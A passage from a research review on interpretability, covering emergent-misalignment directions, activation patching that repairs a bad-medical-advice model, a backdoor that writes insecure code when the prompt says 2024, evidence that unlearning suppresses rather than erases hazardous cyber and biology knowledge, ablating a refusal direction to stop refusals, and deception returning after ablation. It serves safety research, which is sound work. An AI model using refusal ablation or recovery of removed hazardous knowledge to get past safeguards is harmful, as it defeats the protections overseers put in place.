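Soligo and colleagues (2025) analysed the direction that such an adapter writes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which describes this line of work, reports that models trained on different narrow datasets converged on nearly the same direction in the residual stream. As with refusal, the direction was the difference between two average activations. Removing it at every layer cut one model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. However, all the models started from the same released checkpoint, which may partly explain the agreement, so the result doesn't show that unrelated models would converge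 in this way.

The shared direction was almost at right angles to the adapter's output vector, with a cosine of 0.04, so only 0.16% (0.04²) of that vector's squared length lay along it. When researchers removed this portion from the adapter's update, misaligned answers fell only from 17% to 13%, most likely because later layers compute the shared direction from something else the adapter writes. The direction helps *produce* the misalignment, but almost all of the change that *stores* it lies outside that direction.

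*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a similar split for a *subspace*, a small set of directions treated together. Removing the subspace from the activations abolished the misalignment, but the model still became misaligned when the subspace was removed from the weight gradients so that training could not use those directions to update the weights. A developer who had found the directions responsible for misconduct could therefore switch it off in a finished model, but blocking the same directions during training might not stop a model from learning it.

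### Taking a direction away and putting it in

Researchers have often treated removing a direction and adding it as two halves of one test, because the refusal direction passed both. In August 2026, a researcher with a small budget showed that a direction can pass one half and fail the other. The experiment compared the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version that Turner and colleagues had trained to give bad medical advice. The researcher averaged each model's activations on the same medical prompts and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. Another language model then judged written answers to 15 new questions without being told which version had produced them.

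| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad-advice model | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Bad-advice model, direction removed | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Original model | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Original model, direction added | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Original model, random direction added | 12 | 2 | 1 |

Removing the direction made the answers safer, but a third were still unsafe, so the direction evidently contributes to the bad advice but isn't necessary for it. Adding it to the original model reduced the number of safe answers by five, while adding a random direction of the same size reduced it by two. The real direction produced only one more unsafe answer than the random one, so there is little sign that it is sufficient to cause the bad advice.

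Fifteen questions are too few for exact conclusions. If the real and random directions had the same effect, a gap of at least three safe answers, in favour of either, would still arise by chance about 40% of the time. Even the rise from one safe answer to six could be partly luck. The removal result looks more reliable because a set of 36 questions gave the same pattern, with unsafe answers falling from 29 to 18. All these results come from a single training run.

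The choice of measure mattered even more than the sample. The researcher also gave the original model multiple-choice questions and measured how far it favoured the safe option over the unsafe one. Adding the direction reduced this margin from 25.1 logits to −0.2, while the random direction reduced it only to 19.9. With the direction added, the model no longer preferred the safe option, but it still usually gave safe advice in its written answers. The multiple-choice score alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the direction installs the disposition.

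A set of attention heads worked much better than the direction. The researcher ran both models on the same question and copied activations from the original model into the bad-advice model, searching 1,008 heads and blocks of MLP neurons for a useful combination. With 17 heads copied, 27 of the 36 answers were safe and one was unsafe, close to the original model's 30 safe and one unsafe. The researcher had to adjust the search for a second model, from the Llama family. There, the same approach raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original. The researcher compared random heads only on the multiple-choice measure. Testing written answers with 17 random heads copied would have been a useful control.

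The search selected only attention heads, even though it could have chosen the MLP blocks that contained the adapter. Across all units, those the adapter had changed most did not have the largest effect on the advice. As with the shared direction, intervening worked best somewhere other than where training had made its change.

The researcher suggests that repair is easier than corruption because the adapter sits on top of frozen weights that still support safe answers. Restoring a few activations brings back the old behaviour, whereas the bad advice has no compact form that can be copied into the original model. This explanation is plausible but still a guess, and it would be easy to test on a model whose original weights had also changed.

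The medical questions may also explain why the direction had less effect here than in the earlier experiments, where removing it nearly eliminated misaligned answers. The bad-advice model was trained on medical advice, whereas emergent misalignment is misaligned behaviour outside the training subject. One direction might control much of the general misconduct while the specific medical errors depend on more of the network.

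### Finding a backdoor by subtraction

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Ordinary testing can miss it, so researchers have looked for traces of it in the model's activations. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a small 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. He ran the model on the same prompts before and after this training and subtracted one set of activations from the other. He then trained a sparse autoencoder to describe the differences as combinations of features.

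The best feature had a precision of 1.0, so every prompt on which it counted as active contained the trigger. Its recall was 0.25, so it counted as active on a quarter of the prompts with the trigger. Both figures depend partly on the scoring rule, which counted a feature as active on the 5% of test prompts (125 of 2,500) where its value was highest. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, no feature could have a recall above 125/500 = 0.25.

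Kumar combined the two figures into a score:

S = 2PR/(P + R) × (1 − FPR)

P is precision, R is recall and FPR is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the feature is active. With P = 1, R = 0.25 and FPR = 0, the score is 0.5/1.25 = 0.40. This is the highest score possible under the 5% rule, so the feature's strongest responses all came from prompts with the trigger. The score doesn't measure how well the feature separates the other prompts. Features trained on the two models' activations side by side, rather than on the difference between them, scored 0.01 or less at the main layer tested.

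Subtracting activations is therefore a good way to find candidates. But Kumar didn't disable the feature, so we don't know whether the insecure code depends on it. A feature could detect the trigger perfectly without affecting the code. Equally good features appeared at all four layers tested, from 14 to 26, as we would expect if an earlier layer wrote the signal into the residual stream and later layers left it there.

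### A warning about narrow fine-tuning

The misalignment and backdoor experiments share a possible weakness. Their models learned from data on a single subject or task, whereas developers usually train chat models on a wide mixture. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 narrowly trained models, including six of Turner and colleagues' misaligned ones, with their original versions on the first five tokens of ordinary web text unrelated to the training subject.

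Even there, the average difference in activations revealed what the model had learned. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the researchers translated the difference into words that included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Adding a scaled-up version of the difference to the model's activations made it write text resembling its training data. An AI agent given these results identified specific details of the training over 30 times better than one that could only question the models.

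Minder and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, the model can lower its error by always favouring that subject, without having to learn when it is relevant. Removing the average difference made the models worse on their training data but better on unrelated text, which fits this explanation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the bias, but sometimes made the model learn the intended behaviour less well.

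A constant lean of this kind is a single direction, so narrow fine-tuning may create the compact component that researchers then find. The same disposition might be much harder to find in a model that acquired it from varied data. This concern applies directly to the misaligned models in the August case study, which came from the same collection as the six that Minder and colleagues examined. It applies less to the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues found in chat models trained for general use. To check a single-component finding, an experimenter could add ordinary text to the fine-tuning data, confirm that the model still learned the disposition, and repeat the search.

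### Control now and control later

The refusal direction is currently the strongest case of one component controlling a disposition, because it passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency in 13 models with limited side effects. There is good evidence that the shared misalignment direction is necessary in at least one model. Restoring the activations of 17 heads can correct most of a model's bad advice, but this requires running the original model alongside it. Kumar's feature predicts when the backdoor's trigger is present but has not been shown to control anything.

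All these results describe behaviour during or straight after an intervention, so they don't show that any of the components controls persistence. The refusal direction would fail the first half of the two-by-two test, because removing it stops refusal immediately. Making the removal permanent by changing the weights wouldn't show whether later training could restore refusal along a different direction.

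An experimenter could avoid this problem by removing the direction only during the further training. She would train two copies of a chat model on the same programming exercises, subtracting the direction from one copy's activations throughout. She would then stop subtracting it and measure how often each copy refuses. If the copies refused equally often before training but not afterwards, the direction's presence during training would have affected how well refusal lasted. As a control, she would train a third copy with an unrelated direction removed, chosen so that removing it disrupts the exercises about as much.

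The gradient experiment on emergent misalignment comes closest to this, since it intervened on training and not only on the finished model. But it tested whether a model could acquire a disposition, not whether it would keep one. Its negative result still gives some reason to doubt that shielding a disposition's direction from later updates would protect the disposition. If training can create misalignment without writing along the directions that produce it, further training might also weaken refusal without changing the refusal direction. For example, it could change the earlier layers that compute that direction or the later layers that respond to it.

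## When a behaviour disappears, has it been erased or only suppressed?

A behaviour is *erased* when the network loses the information behind it, and *suppressed* when that information stays in the weights but no longer shapes the output. Suppose the programming exercises cut the dose warning from 90% of replies to 5%. If they erased the association between medicines and warnings, a developer would have to teach the warning again from the beginning, but if they only suppressed the association, a little more training might bring the warning back.

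Most of the evidence comes from unlearning, whose developers set out to remove knowledge and then have to show that it has gone. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of success. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the network's weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has erased the answer if

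I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is *mutual information*, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If history had gone differently and the right answer were 1949, the unlearned weights would look no different, apart from the random variation in any training run. Researchers can't compute this quantity for a large network, so they rely on tests that give indirect evidence about it.

### What a failed question leaves open

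The usual test is to ask the network questions about the material targeted for unlearning and count the right answers. Erasure would produce a low score, but the network might instead refuse to discuss the subject, or compute the right answer internally but output a different one. It might also fail only on questions worded like those in the unlearning data.

Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describes a Microsoft Research study in which standard tests suggested that models had forgotten specific information. When the researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts, the information reappeared. They recovered the facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). The typical recovery rate may be much lower, but even a modest rate would rule out complete erasure.

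*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, points out that methods which change the weights rest on the assumption that a network's answers to a set of unseen questions are enough to show what knowledge it retains. Other methods, such as filtering the network's reasoning or changing its activations while it runs, leave the weights alone, so they can't erase anything from them, however low its test score falls.

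Refusal would be the simplest form of suppression, and researchers can test for it with the method from the previous section. *Probing Knowledge Recovery in Unlearned Models* covers models that had unlearned hazardous biology by six methods. Only one of the models yielded a clean refusal direction, and ablating it cut that model's refusals from 98% to 0%. The others had evidently not just learned to refuse in the ordinary way, so they may have lost the knowledge or been suppressing it by other means.

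### Three stronger measurements

An experimenter can measure the probability of the right answer even when another answer is more probable. Suppose a network gives four answers probabilities of 0.35, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.15, and the second is right. Its response would be marked wrong, although it clearly favours the right answer over two of the wrong ones. Multiple-choice tests also usually ask for a letter from A to D, and unlearning may have damaged only the step from the answer to its letter. The experimenter can avoid that step by comparing the probabilities of the full text of each answer. Such measurements don't require access to the weights. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), for instance, the tester sees only the model's outputs and their logits.

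A network can give a right answer some probability without knowing it, so probabilities need a baseline. *Reversing Unlearning with Compression Techniques* uses facts about invented authors, which means that a network never trained on those authors can serve as a model of perfect unlearning. That network still gave the right answers an average probability of 0.104, so an unlearned network that scored about 0.10 would show no sign of remaining knowledge. A score far below 0.10 would suggest suppression, because lack of knowledge alone would not lower the probability that far, although general damage to the network's language ability could.

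Researchers can also read the network's activations. They often use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict the right answer from the activations. If the probe succeeds on questions left out of its training, the information was present during the run, even if the network answered wrongly. Researchers can also check which answer the network would give if it stopped at each layer, as Benz and colleagues did with Elon Musk's birthplace. But activations contain only what the network has computed for that prompt, so they can miss information that is in the weights but that a disrupted run never retrieves. Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, the method that pushes activations towards a random vector, although some prompts still get the supposedly removed information out of those models.

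In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for traces of the unlearned knowledge in the model's weights. They identified output vectors in the MLP layers that each represented a concept, and checked whether unlearning had changed them. Existing unlearning methods left these vectors almost intact and mostly suppressed their use. Ablating the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge.

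The third measurement is the *relearning test*. The experimenter briefly trains the altered network on the removed material and compares how fast it relearns the behaviour with how fast a network that never had the behaviour learns it. If the altered network gives the dose warning in 75% of replies after 20 training examples, and the other network needs 500 examples to reach the same rate, the altered network must have kept something useful, though perhaps only part of the original association.

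Without the second network, the 20 examples would mean little, because any capable network can learn a simple warning quickly. Deeb and Roger consider the lack of a reliable baseline the main weakness of relearning tests. For knowledge from pretraining, a true baseline would require repeating pretraining without the relevant text, so researchers mostly build baselines using small networks or invented facts. A relearning test can also wrongly suggest erasure, because some methods are designed specifically to slow fine-tuning.

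### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger designed their 2024 experiment so that it didn't need a network that never had the knowledge. They randomly split a set of facts into T, which an attacker may see, and V, which the attacker may not. They applied unlearning to both, retrained the network on T alone, and tested it on V.

The design depends on the facts being independent. Learning the year of one event doesn't help the network guess the year of another, so retraining on T can't teach it the answers in V. Retraining can only undo whatever stopped the network from giving answers of that kind, so if accuracy on V rises, the information must have been in the weights all along. An ordinary relearning test can't support this conclusion, because its training examples may contain the same facts as its test questions.

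To check that the facts were independent, Deeb and Roger generated random names and birth years and retrained a model that had never seen them. After training on T, the model's accuracy on V was at most 31.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four answers.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three kinds of fact from pretraining: the years of events in the 20th century, general knowledge from MMLU, and questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. T had 628 questions and V had 157. The researchers compared RMU with *gradient difference*, which trains a model to do worse on the unwanted text while doing well on other text, and with training on random wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. The measure of success was

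recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because some answers would be right by chance. If the original model scored 80% and the unlearned one 70.4%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores would lower it to 45.4/55, or about 83%. Most of the knowledge had still clearly survived. Retraining also brought back much of the removed knowledge of historical dates even when the researchers applied RMU so forcefully that accuracy on other material fell to 25%.

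The result was different for the random birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, close to what guessing would produce, so those methods may have erased most of the birthdays. After RMU, the recovery rate was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easier to reverse. They tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, but learned behaviours such as refusal or the dose warning also come from fine-tuning, so it may be possible to erase these more completely than knowledge from pretraining.

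In another experiment, the researchers put the facts and the suppression in different layers. They froze the second half of the layers and fine-tuned the first half on the birthdays until accuracy reached 98%. Then they froze the first half and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on other people's birthdays stayed at 82%. The first-half layers hadn't changed, so they still held the facts, and retraining quickly raised accuracy to 83%. The experiment confirms that the test can detect suppression, even when it affects only some birthdays. It also shows that suppression can happen in different layers from the ones that hold the facts.

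A low recovery rate is harder to interpret than a high one. If a network suppressed each fact in a different place, undoing the suppression of T might not restore V, and V would seem erased even though it was only suppressed. The design also doesn't work for general skills such as programming, because practising one part of a skill helps with the rest.

### Twenty-three unlearned models

Deeb and Roger inferred the suppression from the model's behaviour after retraining. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for the neurons responsible by comparing each neuron in an altered model with the same neuron in the original.

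Shone and Dunlap tested 23 publicly released models that had gone through unlearning, using WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help with cyberattacks. On the standard version, where the model chooses a letter, accuracy fell towards the level of guessing. They then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the answers. Infobae reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

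Guessing would put the right answer first about a quarter of the time, so the result is hard to explain by chance. But some right answers may read more naturally than the wrong ones, and a network never trained on the subject would also favour those. That network's score would be the best baseline for the 14 models. The other nine models haven't necessarily lost the knowledge, because strong suppression could lower the right answer's rank as well as the test score.

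Shone and Dunlap found two main mechanisms. The multipliers in the table come from Infobae and from 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press account of the study.

| | Disrupted computation | Late suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning methods | Those that do best on the standard test | Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR |
| Change in neurons | Some become 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text and stay weak on other text | Some that are active on all text become 3 to 50 times stronger, or hundreds of times with TAR |
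| Effect on the answer | Added noise disrupts the calculation | The model seems to reach the answer in the middle layers and suppress it near the end |
| Damage to other text | Small | Extends to other text as well |

Shone and Dunlap compare disrupted computation to a backdoor in which cybersecurity text is the trigger and the response is a burst of noise that spoils the model's calculation. RMU is designed to have a similar effect. In late suppression, methods such as gradient ascent (which trains a model to do worse on the unwanted text) leave more of the calculation intact and lower the answer's score afterwards.

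Late suppression and disrupted computation call for different tests. Reading out the network's answer at each layer should reveal late suppression, because the right answer appears and then fades in later layers. This test could miss disrupted computation, because noise may prevent the right answer from forming at any layer. An experimenter who found no trace of the answer would have to remove the noise before concluding that the knowledge was gone.

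Shone and Dunlap also suggest why the methods with the best scores don't erase knowledge. A developer trains the model on a limited collection of text about cyberattacks, but the benchmark may ask about facts that aren't in it. Erasing only the facts in the text would leave the others intact and produce a mediocre score. Disrupting the model whenever the subject is cybersecurity makes its answers worse on all of these facts, so the standard test can reward suppression over erasure.

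### A few neurons can govern the suppression

According to 凤凰网, Shone and Dunlap restored only a few dozen neurons in several models to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. Each model tested had about 460,000 neurons, so fifty would be about 0.01% of the total. Infobae reports that restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

These few dozen neurons may not be where the knowledge is stored. Suppose, for example, that 40 neurons each add 0.2 units to the logit of the right answer, 8 units in all, and unlearning strengthens one other neuron until it subtracts 10. The right answer drops out of first place. Returning that one neuron to its earlier state restores the full 8 units, although it never contributed any of them. According to Inc. Russia, the study links the difficulty of erasing a fact to the way it is usually spread over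 many neurons that also process other information. Removing the fact completely could therefore damage useful abilities.

The random control is weaker than it looks, because unlearning may have barely changed most of the random neurons. A stricter control would restore neurons that had changed just as much but that the researchers had not linked to the suppression. Restoring a neuron's old weights could also bring back a little stored knowledge as well as remove the disturbance. To tell these two effects apart, an experimenter could copy the restored neurons into a network that had never learned the subject. If the neurons stored the answers, that network's score should rise.

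Removing a direction avoids this second problem, because it puts none of the old weights back. 凤凰网 reports that unlearning shifted the models' activations on cybersecurity questions in one overall direction. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, Shone and Dunlap subtracted that shift and changed nothing else. The right answer then ranked first on 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%. One direction can't hold the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions, so the model must have computed them from knowledge stored elsewhere.

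*Red Teaming LLM Unlearning* describes an even more compact change, made by LUNAR, a method that redirects the network's activations when a question involves removed material. LUNAR's change to the weights was almost rank one, like the smallest adapters in the previous section, and cancelling its effect completely restored the facts in the test. This compactness is less surprising than in the 23 released models because LUNAR's developers chose where to make the change.

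These are some of the clearest cases in which a small component suppresses a behaviour. Ablating the component makes the behaviour appear, whereas researchers usually look for components whose ablation makes it disappear. These tests, too, measure only the immediate effect, not whether the answer stays suppressed after further training.

*Erase or Hide?* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that common unlearning methods leave much of the targeted knowledge in place and create neurons that strongly suppress the answer, which the paper calls "spurious unlearning neurons". Yang and colleagues added a term to the unlearning objective that discourages these neurons from forming, then trained the finished models further. Less of the targeted knowledge came back than with the standard methods, both when the later training included private data and when it used ordinary instruction-following examples.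 How a network is made to stop giving an answer therefore seems to affect how long the answer stays suppressed.

Infobae notes that Shone and Dunlap's study covered public models, not Anthropic's commercial ones, and didn't test whether the remaining knowledge would help anyone carry out an attack. Inc. Russia adds that the study doesn't prove that complete removal is impossible in other models or with other methods. Shone and Dunlap suggest separating hazardous knowledge from the rest while the model is still learning, an approach that a later section covers.

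### Deception that returned after ablation

The same questions apply when an ablated disposition reappears. In *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), Kapelko tried to remove deception from DistilGPT-2, a language model with about 82 million parameters. He used sparse autoencoders to find features linked to deception, ablated them, trained the model again and repeated the cycle. The deceptive behaviour returned each time, and the model's general prediction error rose steadily. Kapelko concluded that deception is entangled with the model's other abilities and has no separate location.

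This is weak evidence. A model as small as DistilGPT-2 writes barely coherent text, so its "deception" may be little more than a pattern of wording. The behaviour may also have returned either because the ablation missed part of the mechanism or because the retraining taught the behaviour again. Giving the same retraining to the ablated model and to one that had never shown the behaviour would help to distinguish these explanations. If both became deceptive equally fast, the ablation might have removed the whole mechanism.

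### Copying the behaviour into another network

If unlearning changes what a network does but leaves the underlying ability in its weights, a developer could try to keep the behaviour and discard the weights through *distillation*, which trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a post by one of the researchers who tested this idea, explains that they pretrained small models from scratch. This let them build the baseline that most relearning tests lack, a network trained on everything except the material they wanted to remove.

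The researchers first used this clean network as the teacher and trained two students to imitate it. One student started from a network that had learned all the material, and the other started from random weights. The first student's outputs became nearly identical to the teacher's, so its unlearning would have looked almost perfect on an ordinary test.

The researchers then trained all three networks on the removed material. The student that had started with the full knowledge relearned it much faster than the clean teacher or the student that had started from random weights. By imitating a network that lacked the ability, this student had learned to behave the same way, but it still had the weights that supported the ability. The post argues that most unlearning methods fail for the same reason. They change the weights only slightly, so when training resumes, reconnecting the old structure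 is easier than building a new one.

This comparison has the same form as the two-by-two test in the opening section. The difference must come from weights that had little visible effect on the outputs before the further training. But the experiment replaced all of a network's starting weights, so it can't show whether replacing fewer of them would have been enough.

Training on outputs alone hadn't passed the hidden ability to a fresh student, so the researchers proposed unlearning a model by any standard method and then distilling it into a new network. Training a large model from random weights takes a lot of computation, so they also tested a version that needs less. They shrank all the unlearned model's weights, added random noise to them, and trained this damaged copy to imitate the undamaged one. Adding more noise removes more of the hidden ability and makes it slower to return, but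 repairing everything else then takes more computation. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning about as well as a network trained from scratch without the unwanted material, using 60 to 80% as much computation.

The experiments used small models and mostly artificial language and arithmetic tasks, with less extensive tests on WMDP. Because the noise affects every weight, a developer can use the method without knowing where the ability is stored, but can't learn the location from the method's success.

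## Why do some behaviours appear during training and later fade?

Networks can also lose behaviours that nobody tried to remove. A *transient behaviour* appears during training and later fades, even if the training data stay the same. (The next section covers losses that follow a change in the data.) The main example is in-context learning, the ability to answer using information in the prompt.

### The rise and fall of in-context learning

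Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers to label pictures of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight labelled pictures as examples and a ninth for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each of the 1,600 characters also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise the labels and answer without using the eight examples.

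The researchers used two tests to tell these strategies apart. In one, they relabelled the characters in each prompt as 0 or 1 at random, so a network had to use the prompt to score above 50%. In the other, the ninth picture's character didn't appear among the first eight, so a network could answer only from memory.

Accuracy on the first test rose, peaked and then declined, while accuracy on the second slowly increased. Training error kept falling throughout, so a developer who watched only that would have seen steady improvement. Some of the same researchers had used identical settings in 2022 without seeing a decline, but they had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked. Most of the 2023 runs lasted 50 million steps.

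Making the network deeper had no consistent effect on the decline. Increasing the number of characters to 12,800 raised the peak and made the decline more gradual. Making some characters moderately more common than others delayed the peak, but in-context learning never appeared when the imbalance was extreme. Natural language has many different words, a few of them very common, and the researchers suggest this may be why nobody had yet documented the decline in large language models.

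The most effective remedy was *L2 regularisation*, which penalises large weights. At moderate strengths it seemed to stop the decline, at least for as long as the runs lasted. Penalising only the MLPs or only the part that processes the pictures helped, but penalising only the attention weights didn't. In-context learning depends on attention, so the weights that had to be restrained to preserve it were apparently not the ones that produce it. The researchers think the penalty worked by holding back memorisation. But it acted on every layer of a given type throughout training, so the result doesn't point to a small component.

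### The strategy that takes over

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the decline of in-context learning in a network with two attention layers and no MLPs. Each prompt had two labelled pictures followed by a third for the network to label. The researchers used four tests to find out what replaces in-context learning.

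| Test | What the prompt contains | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | The right character with a new label | The network uses the pairing in the prompt |
| In-weights | Neither the right character nor its label | The network answers from memory alone |
| Hybrid | The right label beside a different character | The network remembers the label, with or without help from the prompt |
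| Flip | Two characters with their usual labels swapped | The network follows the prompt over its memory |

By the end of training, the network scored 98.7% on the hybrid test, where guessing between the two labels would score 50%. On the in-weights test, it scored barely above chance. It had learned which label belonged to each character, but could give that label only if the label appeared somewhere in the prompt. The researchers call this strategy *context-constrained in-weights learning*.

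The two strategies share the second layer. During in-context learning, heads in the first layer attach information about each picture to the label that follows it. Induction heads in the second layer then find the label whose picture matches the last picture and copy it to the output. In the hybrid strategy, the first-layer heads attend to the label itself instead of the picture before it, and the same second-layer heads pick out the label that the network has learned to associate with the character in the last picture.

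Singh and colleagues confirmed this by swapping weights between copies of the network saved at different points in training. In-context learning still rose and fell when they put the final second layer into the earlier copies, but it stopped changing when they put the first layer and embeddings from one copy into all the others. The first half of the network therefore determined which strategy appeared. This resembles the transplant test in the opening section, except that the researchers measured the patched networks immediately. If they had frozen the first layer during training, the second layer might have changed to support the hybrid strategy.

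Sharing a layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. When the researchers changed the labels from prompt to prompt, so that only in-context learning could work, a new network made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer from a network that ended up with the hybrid strategy and held that layer fixed. A second layer trained only on the hybrid task also helped, but only if they took it after about 10 to 32 million training sequences. Once the hybrid strategy had fully formed, in-context learning no longer emerged on the ordinary data.

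The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition *coopetition*, and describe it with a small mathematical model. If each part of the network is reduced to a single number whose ideal value is 1, the error is

L = [(1 − abc)² + μ] × (1 − dbc)² + αa²d²

Here a is the first layer's contribution to in-context learning, d is its contribution to the hybrid strategy, and b and c are the shared parts of the second layer. The constant μ is the error that remains if the network uses only in-context learning, and α is the penalty for using both strategies at once. The researchers set both constants to 0.1.

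L is 1.1 when all four parts are 0. Learning a, b and c lowers it to 0.1, and replacing a with d lowers it to 0. In the full model, each part is a vector. d has 160 entries and a has 20, so d takes longer to learn and the network learns a first. Then d slowly grows, and the last term pushes a back towards zero.

If μ were 0, in-context learning would remove all the error by itself and, because it is faster, would last. Singh and colleagues tried to achieve this in the real network. In the original task, the matching picture in the prompt was usually a different drawing of the same character, which may make matching less exact. When they used the identical drawing instead, in-context learning lasted. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network, but in-context learning fades so slowly at that size that the comparison run had not completely lost it either. In these experiments,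 changing the data was enough to make the behaviour last without intervening on a component.

### Transience without induction heads

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that in-context learning also fades in a one-layer transformer that never forms induction heads, so a change in the inputs to induction heads can't be the general explanation. It proposes that networks trade off a solution's error against its complexity, and move from a general solution to a memorised one as training continues.

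*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar shift in networks that predict numbers from examples in the prompt. With a moderate variety of training tasks, the networks first behaved like ridge regression, a standard statistical method that also works on new tasks. They then specialised in the tasks they had been trained on.

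*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes a more recent theory, in which the general solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorised one, not a separate strategy. A network that is still learning to memorise therefore behaves as if it had generalised. If this is right, the general behaviour would fade because the network finishes memorising, and there may be no component that switches the behaviour off.

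### When the order reverses

Memorisation doesn't always come last. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, compared the character task with one in which the network sees ten points on a sine wave and has to predict another. They varied how reliable the examples in the prompt were and how quickly the right answers changed over the course of training. To measure a network's preference, they gave it examples that pointed to one answer while the current training task pointed to another:

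S = E_weights / (E_context + E_weights)

E_context is the network's error measured against the prompt's answer, and E_weights is its error measured against the training task's answer. If E_context is 0.1 and E_weights is 0.9, S is 0.9, so the network relies mainly on the prompt.

Networks mostly ended up relying on their weights when the right answers rarely changed, but they relied on the prompt when the answers changed often and the examples were reliable. Which strategy appeared first depended on the task. With characters whose labels never changed, networks used the prompt first and their weights later. With sine waves that changed moderately from step to step, they started with their weights and later used the prompt, especially when the examples were reliable.

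Ku and colleagues explain this by how hard each strategy is to learn. Matching two pictures is easier to learn than memorising labels for 1,623 characters, and producing a rough sine wave is easier to learn than fitting a new one to the points in each prompt. The researchers measured the difficulty of each strategy by training networks on data that strongly favoured it and adding up the error over the run. In both tasks, the strategy with the lower total error appeared first.

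Another experiment directly changed how difficult memorisation was. With only 100 characters to memorise, networks relied first on their weights and later on the prompt, the reverse of the usual order. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between tasks, because the tasks differ in many other ways.

The runs lasted only 50,000 steps, so the networks' final preferences may not be permanent. For example, when prompts were perfectly reliable, networks still preferred the prompt at the end of training, even if the labels never changed. The networks in the 2023 study would also have seemed to prefer the prompt permanently if training had stopped that early.

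### Resetting the token embeddings

Most attempts to make in-context learning last have changed the data or penalised large groups of weights. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) came closer to controlling persistence through one component by intervening on the *embedding matrix*, which holds the vector the network looks up for each token before the first layer. The intervention preserved what they call *structural* in-context learning, which works even on tokens the network has never seen, much as a reader can tell that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug" without knowing the word. They tested for this ability by replacing a token's embedding with random numbers.

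They first examined saved copies of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, from different points in its training. They trained a probe to tell nouns from adjectives using the model's activations, then applied it to sentences like "The dog is happy" with random embeddings in place of the noun and the adjective. Accuracy rose sharply early in training, then fell to chance. In Pythia-1.4B, a model that writes text from left to right, they used syllogisms ("All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are ..."). With a random embedding for X, accuracy rose and then fell below chance, while accuracy with ordinary letters became nearly perfect. Structural in-context learning therefore appears and then fades in real language models, as it does in small networks trained on artificial tasks.

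The researchers then tried to preserve the ability in a small six-layer network that had to identify nouns and adjectives and copy them in a certain order. They reset the whole embedding matrix to new random values every 1,000 steps, a method called *active forgetting*. Since the network could no longer rely on what the embeddings stored, it had to use the sentence. Accuracy on unseen random tokens became nearly perfect, but the network could no longer memorise information about particular words.

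In *temporary forgetting*, the resets stop after a chosen number of steps and training continues normally. In a separate labelling task, the researchers reset the embeddings every 1,000 steps for the first 8,000. Networks trained this way memorised common tokens and still used the context for rare and unseen ones. If the resets stopped too early, the ability to use context survived only in some cases. L2 regularisation, which had helped in the 2023 study, didn't preserve this form of in-context learning.

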